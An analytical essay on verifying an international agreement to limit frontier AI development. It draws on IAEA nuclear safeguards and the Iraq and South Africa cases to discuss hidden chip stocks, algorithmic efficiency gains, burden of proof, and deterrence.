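Nuclear inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity" of material rather than trying to account for every gram. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines this as the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At each facility, inspectors aim to do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity or more during a material balance period. The agency says it cannot give absolute assurance and seeks to give "credible assurances" instead.

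Inspectors' deadlines also depend on the material. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in used reactor fuel. Inspectors therefore have to check the metal more often. A significant quantity for AI would likewise have to specify both a number of chips and how long they would take to produce something dangerous.

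The nuclear figures are open to question. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed values in 1977 for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the rate of false alarms, but called them provisional guidelines for planning, not requirements. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb. The IAEA uses 8 kg for plutonium, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. But if a state can build a weapon from less than 8 kg, the current inspections could miss the diversion of enough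 plutonium for one.

A comparable limit for AI would be harder to set. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, while the number of chips needed for a given AI model falls every year. Hidden chips can also be reused for another training run, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. No government has tested how much computing is dangerous, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

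### From hidden chips to training runs

A member of the MIRI team behind Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape it, and adds that nobody really knows. Owners might hide chips before the agreement starts, or pool gaming cards. To see what these chips could do, one can convert them into training computing:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

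*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) counts an H100 as about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. An H100 reaches the 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> used earlier only with lower-precision arithmetic. At 40% of the lower peak, 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, and 500,000 would perform about 6.3 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

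The true number could be higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are attributable to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. The paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most of these owners are probably not hiding anything and would declare their chips under an agreement, so the figure applies before inspections begin.

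The table compares these amounts with the about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that Scher and colleagues estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025.

| Possible hidden capacity | H100-equivalents | FLOP in one year | Multiple of DeepSeek-R1's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI guess, low end | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 32 |
| MIRI guess, high end | 500,000 | 6.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,600 |
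| One million chips without a known owner | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 3,200 |
| A reader's middle estimate for Plan A | 1,500,000 | 1.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 4,700 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1. Other models of the time used more compute than either. Barnett's figures imply that the leading models of 2025 took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so even the smallest project in the table could train a model on that scale within a year if it had the necessary data and skills. There seems to be no public estimate for the leading models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so nobody outside the companies can say how far behind those models such a project would be.

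A cluster of 10,000 hidden H100s would pass Scher and colleagues' limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under three days, and one of 500,000 would pass it in about 83 minutes. If MIRI's guess is right, tracking chips could keep violations below the level at which they become dangerous, but could not guarantee that nobody breaks the rule. This is one reason to set the legal threshold far below the suspected danger level. Scher and colleagues recommend a conservative threshold because too high a limit could be disastrous, and they note that many models already in use are only slightly above their limit.

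The calculation assumes that all the hidden chips can work on one model. If 500,000 chips sat in 100 unconnected clusters of 5,000, each cluster could perform only about 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its verification research warns that monitoring large data centers gives cheaters a reason to spread their training over many small ones. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. He thinks a competent adversary might evade detection by the providers.

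### Why the limit expires

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate that the computing needed falls about threefold per year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Barnett reports estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times per year.

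The table applies both ends of this range, and two values in between, to a fixed stock of hidden chips. The last column assumes the hidden project starts with a tenth of the computing power it would need to be dangerous. If *g* is the yearly gain and *M* is the initial safety margin, the margin lasts ln(*M*) / ln(*g*) years.

| Yearly gain | Gain over two years | After two years, 10,000 chips do the work of | After two years, 500,000 chips do the work of | A tenfold margin lasts |
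|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 90,000 | 4.5 million | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 360,000 | 18 million | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 256 times | 2.6 million | 128 million | 10 months |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 36 million | 1.8 billion | 7 months |

After two years at the highest rate, 10,000 chips would be equivalent to more than the world's entire stock at the end of 2025. That is hard to believe as a forecast of new capabilities. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, offers a possible explanation: algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it makes new ones possible. A hidden project might then need very little compute to catch up with known models but still need a lot to go beyond them.

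Part of the measured progress may also be out of reach for a project that cannot grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers and rebalancing model size against the amount of training data could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more at larger scales, so a company that buys more chips each year benefits more than a project with a fixed number. This is somewhat reassuring if the hidden cluster is small, but less so if it has 500,000 chips.

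Hidden chips also break, and the Prover may be unable to replace them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters a monitored facility, the Verifier needs to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. But failures alone would offset little of the gain from better algorithms. If 10% of the chips failed each year, 81% would remain after two years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, those remaining chips could do 7.3 times as much as the full stock could at the start. To cancel that gain, two thirds of the chips would have to fail every year. The MIRI team member expects failures to reduce the hidden stock over time but knows of no good estimate of how fast.

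A ban on AI research could make the limit last much longer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) informally estimates that such a ban would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort falls to 10% and ln(*g*) falls in proportion, a threefold yearly gain becomes about 12%, and a tenfold margin lasts 21 years instead of two. Even the 60-fold yearly gain becomes about 1.5-fold, and the same margin lasts more than five years.

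These figures are optimistic. The people who stop will mostly be those who obey the law, while a state could move its best researchers into the hidden project. Progress also may not fall in proportion to effort, especially if AI systems do the research.

### The gap between hidden and open development

The danger of a hidden model also depends on what models other developers have. Suppose it can find security flaws in common software. It could do far less damage if open developers have had a similar model for two years than if nobody else has one, because they may have already repaired most of those flaws. Limiting the gap between hidden and open projects may therefore be more useful than limiting the hidden project's computing. Such a limit could also remain valid as algorithms improve, provided that the open projects improve too.

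Suppose a hidden project knows all the latest methods but has only one fiftieth of the computing power of the leading open project. It can match that project's current model once algorithms have become 50 times more efficient, which takes ln(50) / ln(*g*) years if efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year. This gives the world about 3.6 years to prepare if efficiency triples each year, but less than one year if it grows 60-fold.

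A complete halt removes this protection. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, open developers could train models with at most 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could use more than 100 times as many in a year. The hidden project might start behind the best models from before the halt, but no compliant developer would be pulling ahead of it. A halt can therefore tolerate fewer hidden chips than a slowdown. Supporters of a halt can reply that a slowdown lets the open projects themselves become dangerous.

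### Running a model needs few chips

A limit on training does not limit the use of existing models. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on only a few. If a dangerous model exists before the agreement starts, or somebody steals one, the Prover can skip the training run and use its hidden chips to run the model.

The Verifier could not solve this by having the owner delete the model, because a developer keeps many copies of the weights on different chips during training and regularly saves more. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He concludes that governments should act before anyone trains such a model, though they may not recognize the point of no return until they have passed it.

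The most worrying case is a model that can do AI research. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the rate Cankaya and colleagues assumed, 1,000 hidden chips would generate 2 million tokens per second. If each copy of the model needs 50 tokens per second to work as a researcher (an invented figure), these chips could run 40,000 copies at once. Scher puts the number of people who matter to frontier AI development at thousands or tens of thousands. The comparison exaggerates the threat somewhat, because the copies would also need chips for their experiments.

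### How many chips research needs

To estimate how much computation research requires, Barnett listed 36 improvements used to train two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he totaled the computation used in all the original paper's experiments and recorded the hardware's capacity. About half of the improvements would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer.

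The experiments behind the transformer, the design underlying nearly all large language models, took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations, because they only made the same calculation run faster and could be proven without a full training run. Some of these still required many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's training among chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

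Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, much of the later testing of ideas on larger models, and the secret research of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully than the teams behind these papers did. The computing used for a typical improvement has grown about 2.5-fold each year. If that continued until 2028, the median improvement would take about 1,000 H100s, and a limit on chips would slow research more than it would now.

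Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes their project easier to find. Scher adds that nobody outside the companies has established how much a shortage of computing holds research back.

A hidden project with 10,000 chips could run 1,250 experiments on eight chips each, then use all its chips on the best idea. Even a Verifier who had found every large cluster could not assume that algorithms had stopped improving. An upper limit stated only in chips is therefore incomplete. It also needs either an assumed rate of progress, with a date on which the limit expires, or a separate check on research.

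Scher and colleagues' agreement would restrict both. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the MIRI team suggests that inspectors compare the code of these runs with a list of approved methods. This would stop a Prover from using declared chips to test a secret discovery on a large model. It would not restrict small experiments, since eight H100s would need about five weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Scher lists 28 methods for checking research, including using AI systems to search a company's code for forbidden work and testing its models for unexplained improvements. Neither of these two would reveal a discovery that stayed inside a hidden project.

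### Leaving room for errors that add up

A Prover may have four ways to hide computing: the unconfirmed hours at known sites, chips that the production balance missed, chips rented abroad, and old chips in an unlisted building. Baker and colleagues' buffer of half the threshold for each part is enough when there are only two. If 10,000 H100-equivalents would be dangerous, four allowances of just under 5,000 would let the Prover hide almost 20,000.

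If *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the most that could escape notice in category *i*, the Verifier needs

*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> + … + *e*<sub>*k*</sub> < *m*

In this example, the Verifier could allow just under 2,500 in each category, or give most of the allowance to the category that is hardest to check. It might allow 500 for work on known sites, where a larger sample is fairly easy to take, and 6,000 for chips that predate the agreement.

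Small violations can also add up over time. The IAEA uses the term "protracted diversion" for the removal of nuclear material in small amounts that together reach a significant quantity within one balance period. Since chips last for years, the Verifier should carry any unexplained loss forward into the next period. Otherwise a Prover could take 4,000 chips a year, stay within a yearly allowance of 5,000, and have 12,000 after three years, minus any that had failed.

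All these allowances have to shrink as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an allowance of 2,500 chips would have to fall to about 280 after two years to hold a hidden project to the same capability. The Verifier also needs larger samples to check tighter allowances.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, searches for hidden sites will become ineffective before the other methods do. They consider satellites reliable for sites above 10 megawatts, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100s, and think satellites may miss smaller ones. This is more optimistic than the Federation of American Scientists' range of 50 to 100 megawatts. Inspectors can monitor each declared chip however few are enough for a violation. If the dangerous amount fell to 1,000 chips, they could continue this monitoring, but they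 would have to search a large number of ordinary buildings for hidden sites.

Even a correct total measures only the amount of computing. Baker and colleagues treat it as a separate problem whether a technical rule, such as a maximum number of operations, prevents the harm that worries governments. MIRI's summary describes the computing used in training as a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

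### Imitating the hidden project

Some critics of a halt argue that it would leave governments unable to judge what a hidden project could achieve. After five years without open frontier research, nobody would know what 10,000 chips could do with the best methods then possible. One proposal is for the international authorities to run their own closely supervised project, with as many chips as they think a hidden project might have. They could then measure the rate of progress instead of assuming it, and tighten the limits before a real hidden project became dangerous.

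The main objection is that this project might create the model that the agreement is meant to prevent. Its researchers could lose control of the model, or somebody could steal the weights, and nobody could later prove that every copy was gone. The MIRI team member who discusses the idea has not settled on a view. The project resembles the way companies hire people to attack their own computer systems, but if international supervision made such development safe, there would be less reason for a halt.

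The result would also be an unreliable upper limit. The authorities would have to choose the number of chips from the same uncertain estimates, and a hidden project might have better researchers or a lucky idea. If the supervised project failed to build a dangerous model, that would show only that one team had failed with those resources. Its models would also be hard to test, since MIRI's summary describes AI capabilities as still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them in 2026.

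A more cautious version would train only small models, each using fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and measure how much the computing needed to reach the same test results fell each year. This would give the authorities an estimate of *g* with much less risk. It could miss methods that help only in large training runs, so the authorities would still need to add a margin for them.

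## Who bears the burden of proof when doubt remains

Even after all the counts and searches, a government will still have some suspicion that it can neither confirm nor dismiss. Suppose China has declared its clusters, inspectors have found no others, and the United States still puts the chance of a dangerous hidden one at 5%. If the Prover bears the burden of proof, China faces penalties until it removes the doubt, whereas if the Verifier bears it, China faces none until the United States finds evidence.

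Governments have already faced this decision over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors missed a weapons program in Iraq before 1991, and later reconstructed the history of a dismantled one in South Africa. In 2003 they could not clear Iraq of suspicion, although the suspected stockpiles did not exist.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons. It had declared several facilities at its Tuwaitha research center, and IAEA inspectors checked them twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. The declared material passed inspection while Iraq worked on a nuclear weapon elsewhere.

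In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related facilities. Iraq first denied having any such material, then sent a longer declaration nine days later. An IAEA text that the Federation of American Scientists hosts online lists what the longer declaration still left out, including uranium enrichment plants and sites for developing nuclear weapons.

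When the first inspection team arrived in May, the Iraqis seemed helpful. They showed the inspectors where they had buried highly enriched reactor fuel during the bombing and helped measure it. But the IAEA already knew about this fuel. At other places, the team found buildings stripped, records burned and debris scattered to cover traces of earlier work. Helping with known material was poor evidence of honesty, because a guilty Prover could do it as easily as an innocent one.

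One clue that was harder to remove was the electricity supply at a site called Tarmiya. Iraq had declared that the site made transformers, but the inspectors noticed that the supply was far too large for that. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left. The discs were magnets for separating uranium isotopes.

A second team followed the magnets to a military camp, where guards kept it out for three days. By then the magnets had gone. The inspectors traced them again and arrived at the site's gates without warning. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. The IAEA recorded that Iraq had removed material even after the chief inspector ordered that nothing leave the sites.

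In July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. It had disclosed more only as the evidence and pressure grew. In September inspectors found a progress report on a nuclear weapon in a Baghdad office. When they refused to give the documents back, Iraqi officials held them in the parking lot for days.

Some commentators called the magnetic method obsolete because the United States had abandoned it after the Manhattan Project. Thorne advises keeping an open mind about every possible method. A Verifier that counts only the newest AI chips could make a similar mistake by overlooking a cluster of older ones.

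### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA had inspected Iraq one facility at a time. In routine inspections, inspectors could go only to agreed points within declared facilities, so they checked whether a state's declaration was correct, not whether it was complete. Pierre Goldschmidt, then the agency's head of safeguards, explained in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) that the traditional system had "tacitly assumed" that states declared all their nuclear material.

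According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the agency's governing bodies responded between 1991 and 1993 by reaffirming its right and duty to check for undeclared material as well. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more means of doing so. A state that accepts it must provide:

- information about its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and access to these places
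- access at short notice to every building on a nuclear site
- information about nuclear research, and about the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment
- permission to take environmental samples beyond the declared facilities, where the agency considers this necessary

Access to every building would have let inspectors into the other three quarters of Tuwaitha. More information also gives them more chances to find a contradiction. They can compare the state's account of its program with its equipment, its imports and the traces that nuclear work leaves in the environment.

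If they find no contradiction, the agency reports "no indication" of undeclared nuclear material or activities and concludes that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It does not reach this conclusion as soon as a state signs. For 2006, it drew the conclusion for only 32 of the 75 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, according to its *Safeguards Statement for 2006*, copied on the website of the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. By the end of 2020 it had drawn the conclusion for 72 states, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

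Under IAEA safeguards, a state has to give inspectors enough access that they would probably have noticed a secret program, but it does not have to prove that none exists. If it refuses access, the agency withholds its assurance. Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) quotes the agency's usual finding on Iran at that time, which was that it could confirm Iran had not diverted its declared material but could give no credible assurance that undeclared material was absent. The agency was not accusing Iran of hiding material, and other governments had to decide what to do about the uncertainty.

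An AI agency could report the same way. If a state let inspectors into its data centers but withheld its chip sales records, the agency could vouch for the known clusters and say that it could not rule out others.

### South Africa opens its records

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then secretly dismantled them before IAEA inspections began in 1991. The IAEA's members asked the agency to verify that the country's declared inventory was complete. Harvard's Belfer Center links this request to long-standing claims that South Africa might have a weapons program.

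South Africa let the inspectors see every place they asked to visit. One was Vastrap, an Air Force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal building that their hosts described as a store and workshop. They took samples and found no evidence of nuclear tests. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) reported no evidence that the list of facilities or the inventory of material was incomplete.

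Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons. The inspectors had missed the program even though they had visited Vastrap, where South Africa had completed two shafts for underground tests in the 1970s.

Their finding about the material still held, however. South Africa had removed the uranium from the weapons, melted it down and returned it to the civilian stock before the safeguards agreement took effect. The declaration had to cover the nuclear material that existed in 1991, but not weapons that no longer existed. A Verifier who wants to know about past violations has to ask about them explicitly.

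The government now invited the inspectors to examine the former program. Their hardest task was to check that South Africa had not kept some highly enriched uranium. The total amount of uranium-235 does not change during enrichment, so

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 711 kg of uranium-235. Its operator declared 450 kg of product containing 405 kg of uranium-235, and recorded the uranium-235 content of the waste as 0.28%, or about 279 kg. About 27 kg of uranium-235 would be missing, slightly more than the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. But none would be missing if the waste actually contained 0.307%.

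The inspectors found a discrepancy of this kind at South Africa's pilot enrichment plant. Its managers had measured the product carefully but had no formal program for measuring the waste, which had little financial value. The inspectors reviewed the records of particular periods with the plant's staff, which reduced the discrepancy to a level that normal measurement errors could explain.

They also used thousands of operating records, including those of breakdowns, electricity use and chemical losses, to work out how much the plant could have produced, and concluded that this was consistent with the declared amount. This upper limit did not depend on South Africa's figure for what it had made, and a Verifier needs the same kind of limit for AI chips.

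The method worked partly because of luck. Safeguards agreements require states to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

Even this cooperative Prover could not or would not show everything. It kept the names of its foreign uranium suppliers secret, so the inspectors never saw the shipping documents. It had no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices. In the week before the president's announcement, it destroyed most of the program's classified documents.

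The inspectors themselves recommended destroying some of the remaining evidence, because the drawings and components could have helped someone build a bomb. They asked South Africa to keep the archive for three more months in case they had questions, and then destroy it too. AI inspectors would face the same conflict over the weights and training code of a dangerous model, since the best evidence of what a developer did could also help someone repeat it.

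In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that South Africa's production figures were consistent with its declaration, but did not claim certainty. South Africa also gave inspectors a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the former nuclear program, so they could return if new information appeared.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, with no inspectors present and few records, and the chemical agents it poured out left little for inspectors to measure later. South Africa had also dismantled its nuclear weapons in secret, but its enriched uranium still existed, and inspectors could measure it and compare the amount with what the plant could have produced.

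UNSCOM, the UN commission responsible for these weapons, tried to calculate a balance. It acknowledged in a 1999 UN report that many of its figures rested on totals Iraq had declared, which it had not always been able to verify. If Iraq had understated its production, the balance could look complete while weapons remained, and if Iraq had overstated it, the balance would show missing weapons that had never existed.

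By the late 1990s, the IAEA had a coherent account of Iraq's old nuclear program, but said it could not rule out a duplicate facility that nobody had found. It argued that any attempt to prove the absence of easily hidden things would leave some uncertainty, and that how much to accept was a policy judgment. One of its open questions, in a report that the Acronym Institute republished, was the lack of evidence that Iraq had definitively abandoned its nuclear program. Iraq probably could not have settled this question with any document.

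Missing records made Iraq's position worse, and Iraq had destroyed or hidden many of them itself. Iraq also complained, in a 1997 paper that the IAEA circulated, that the agency had confiscated all its technical reports on the program and left no copies in the country. A Verifier that removes records should leave the Prover a sealed copy if it may later ask questions about them.

In 1998 Iraq and UNSCOM argued over who should define what Iraq still had to do. Iraq wanted a list of remaining questions. Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, objected that a list would replace full disclosure as the standard of proof, because Iraq would answer the questions on it and say nothing about matters the commission had not discovered. His fear was reasonable after Iraq's behavior in 1991. But without a list, even an honest Iraq could not have known when it had done enough.

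Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. By then the Security Council had demanded a full declaration from Iraq and ruled that omissions from it, combined with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach. The IAEA later reported that satellite images had been no substitute for inspections during those four years.

The new inspections produced an unresolved discrepancy over chemical bombs. Iraq had declared using 19,500 in the 1980s, but an Iraqi Air Force document put the number at 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, warned the Security Council not to conclude that the agent existed, though he could not rule it out.

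Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, replied that Iraq had declared or destroyed all its banned weapons and that "it is for the accusers to prove otherwise". The accusers' evidence was also poor. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. Their search teams found no stockpiles, only some old chemical munitions.

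So many governments suspected Iraq because it had lied before, but those lies did not make the later accusation true. The IAEA thought long-term monitoring could go ahead while the nuclear questions remained open, because it had designed the monitoring plan with those questions in mind.

### Who should have to prove what

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the burden of proof on the Prover when the danger is human extinction. He expects leaders who take this danger seriously to require a suspected state to prove to their satisfaction that it is not developing dangerous AI. If the state could not, they would demand more invasive checks and might eventually destroy its AI infrastructure. He calls this "verification at gunpoint" and says leaders should not make such threats lightly.

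The argument rests on the difference in harm between the two possible mistakes. Let *C* be the harm of acting against an innocent Prover, and *H* the harm that the same action prevents if the Prover is guilty. A Verifier who wants to minimize expected harm should act if its suspicion exceeds

*C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *H* is 99 times as large as *C*, the threshold is 1%. In the earlier example of 1,000 Provers, the 820 who passed the search were still under a suspicion of 2.4%. The Verifier would therefore act against all 820, including the 800 who are innocent. The Verifier would need a search with a detection probability of about 96% to bring their suspicion below 1%. If no such search exists, an innocent Prover cannot avoid the Verifier's action by cooperating.

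Setting the threshold also requires an honest estimate of *C*. Bombing the data centers of a nuclear power could start a war that kills millions. If *H* is only four times as large as *C*, the threshold rises to 20%. The MIRI researcher responds to the shortage of good searches by saying that governments would spend billions of dollars improving them. That may work, but under the phrase "to a level I find sufficient", the accuser can still raise the standard after every inspection.

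Aldouri's rule, that the accuser must show evidence, protects innocent Provers much better. It would have prevented the mistake of 2003 if governments had followed it and examined the evidence carefully. But before 1991, it would have protected Iraq's real program. Thorne recalls years of press speculation about secret work in Iraq but no hard information. A Verifier that needs evidence before it can demand access may never get it.

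Another rule is to count a refusal of access against the Prover. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation, or presume that it indicates a substantive one. North Korea's case supports this rule. In 1993 it refused IAEA inspectors access to two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

How much a refusal should count depends on what the Verifier asked for. Suppose that 60% of guilty Provers and 20% of innocent ones would refuse to open a certain warehouse. A refusal triples the odds of guilt, so a suspicion of 20% rises to 43%. If the Verifier instead asks to see a military command center, perhaps 60% of the guilty and 55% of the innocent would refuse. A refusal then raises the suspicion only to 21%. A Verifier could even ask for something unacceptable in order to get a refusal.

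An agreement could divide the burden. The Prover would have to supply a fixed set of records and access, even if no one suspected it. To demand more, the Verifier would have to give a specific reason, such as an unexplained substation or 600 chips missing from a shipment. The Prover could then offer another way to answer the question, but an outright refusal would count against it. War on the Rocks describes a similar arrangement for large training runs, in which a joint secretariat requests access when the evidence suggests a violation, and the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and its consequences.

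Before 1991, this arrangement would have given inspectors access to all of Tuwaitha, though perhaps not to the secret sites elsewhere. In 2003, Iraq's missing records would have justified further monitoring but not a finding of guilt.

The rules should require only records that an honest Prover can have. A company may have bought chips in 2022 and lost the invoices, or a state may not know how many chips its citizens smuggled in. A period in which owners could declare undocumented chips without penalty would leave fewer innocent parties with something to explain. After that, every owner would know which records to keep.

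Accusers may also need a reason to be careful. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that abuses its right to demand an inspection may have to pay part of the inspection's cost.

### How much detection is enough to deter

A Verifier does not have to remove all doubt if it can make cheating a bad bet. Let *G* be the Prover's gain from cheating undetected, *S* its loss if the Verifier catches it, and *p* the detection probability. If complying is worth zero, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pS* on average. This is negative, and the Prover has no reason to cheat, if

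*p* > *G* / (*G* + *S*)

If the loss is 40, the detection probability must exceed 20% for a gain of 10 and 91% for a gain of 400.

The condition assumes that the Verifier never punishes a Prover who complies. Let *f* be the probability that a compliant Prover is punished. Complying is then worth −*fS*, and the required detection probability rises to (*G* + *fS*) / (*G* + *S*). The table uses a loss of 40 throughout.

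| Gain from cheating | Detection needed with no false accusations | If the Verifier punishes 20% of innocent Provers | If it punishes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 40 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 400 | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| 4,000 | 99% | 99.2% | 99.5% |

A state that expects punishment whatever it does may as well cheat, so false accusations weaken deterrence, most of all against Provers with little to gain. Even a Verifier who cares only about preventing violations therefore has a reason not to place an unlimited burden of proof on the Prover.

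The formula assumes that a Prover who is caught loses the gain. But if the Verifier discovers a secret model only after the Prover has used it, the Prover keeps the gain and suffers only the penalty. Cheating is then worth *G* − *pS*. If *G* is 400 and *S* is 40, even certain detection does not deter it.

A decisive lead in AI would strain verification. If a few months of secret work could give one state lasting military or economic dominance, *G* would be enormous, and *S* might shrink because that state could ignore sanctions. War on the Rocks adds that the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring, since warning its rival would weaken its advantage. Monitoring is more plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last.

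Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. An AI agreement may have no such basis if one side could win the race permanently. The MIRI researcher instead argues for an agreement on the assumption that leaders will come to see superintelligent AI as a threat to everyone. A government that believes this has nothing to gain from a secret project, but it would still have to worry about a rival that did not believe it.

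### Transparency and security

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have proposed an explanation, summarized in War on the Rocks, for why arms control is so rare. A state will restrain itself only if it can see enough to judge whether its rival is complying. But the access this requires may also reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war, so the rival may refuse access even when it is complying.

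This problem is worst where satellites and spies are not enough and inspectors must enter sites that do both permitted and forbidden work. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and easy to recognize, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets.

AI computing lies between the two. A large cluster is a visible industrial installation, but it may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies at once. An inspector who checks a declared training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings support military work.

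The trade-off combines with the deterrence condition. Suppose an agreement is worth 20 to each side, with these invented figures for different levels of access:

| Access | Detection probability | Security cost to the Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and sales records only | 30% | 2 |
| Inspectors also count the declared chips | 60% | 6 |
| They also record network traffic and check logs | 85% | 15 |
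| They can go anywhere at any time | 95% | 40 |

If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, the Verifier needs more than 50% detection, and counting chips is enough. If the gain is four times the loss, it needs more than 80%, and both sides can still accept the cost of 15. If the gain is ten times the loss, it needs more than 91%. Only unlimited access would achieve that rate, at a cost of 40, so no agreement would both deter cheating and be worth signing.

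Designs that separate evidence of compliance from secrets could change this result. If sealed rooms and confidential tests cut the cost of the most thorough inspections from 40 to 18, an agreement would become possible again. War on the Rocks calls this separation "filterability". The inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, without trusting their promise to ignore the rest. Nobody has yet shown that this would work against a hostile state.

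Better AI for detecting violations may help less than one would hope, because it can also make the inspected state less willing to provide data. Software that detects a forbidden training run could also infer a laboratory's schedule from a series of harmless reports, or the reliability of a country's computing from its chip failures. The state also has to consider what its rival could learn in ten years by analyzing the stored data with better systems.

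A state may also have reasons for secrecy that have nothing to do with the Verifier. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about the American reaction. An innocent Prover in this position would want the Verifier to believe its denials but its neighbor to doubt them.

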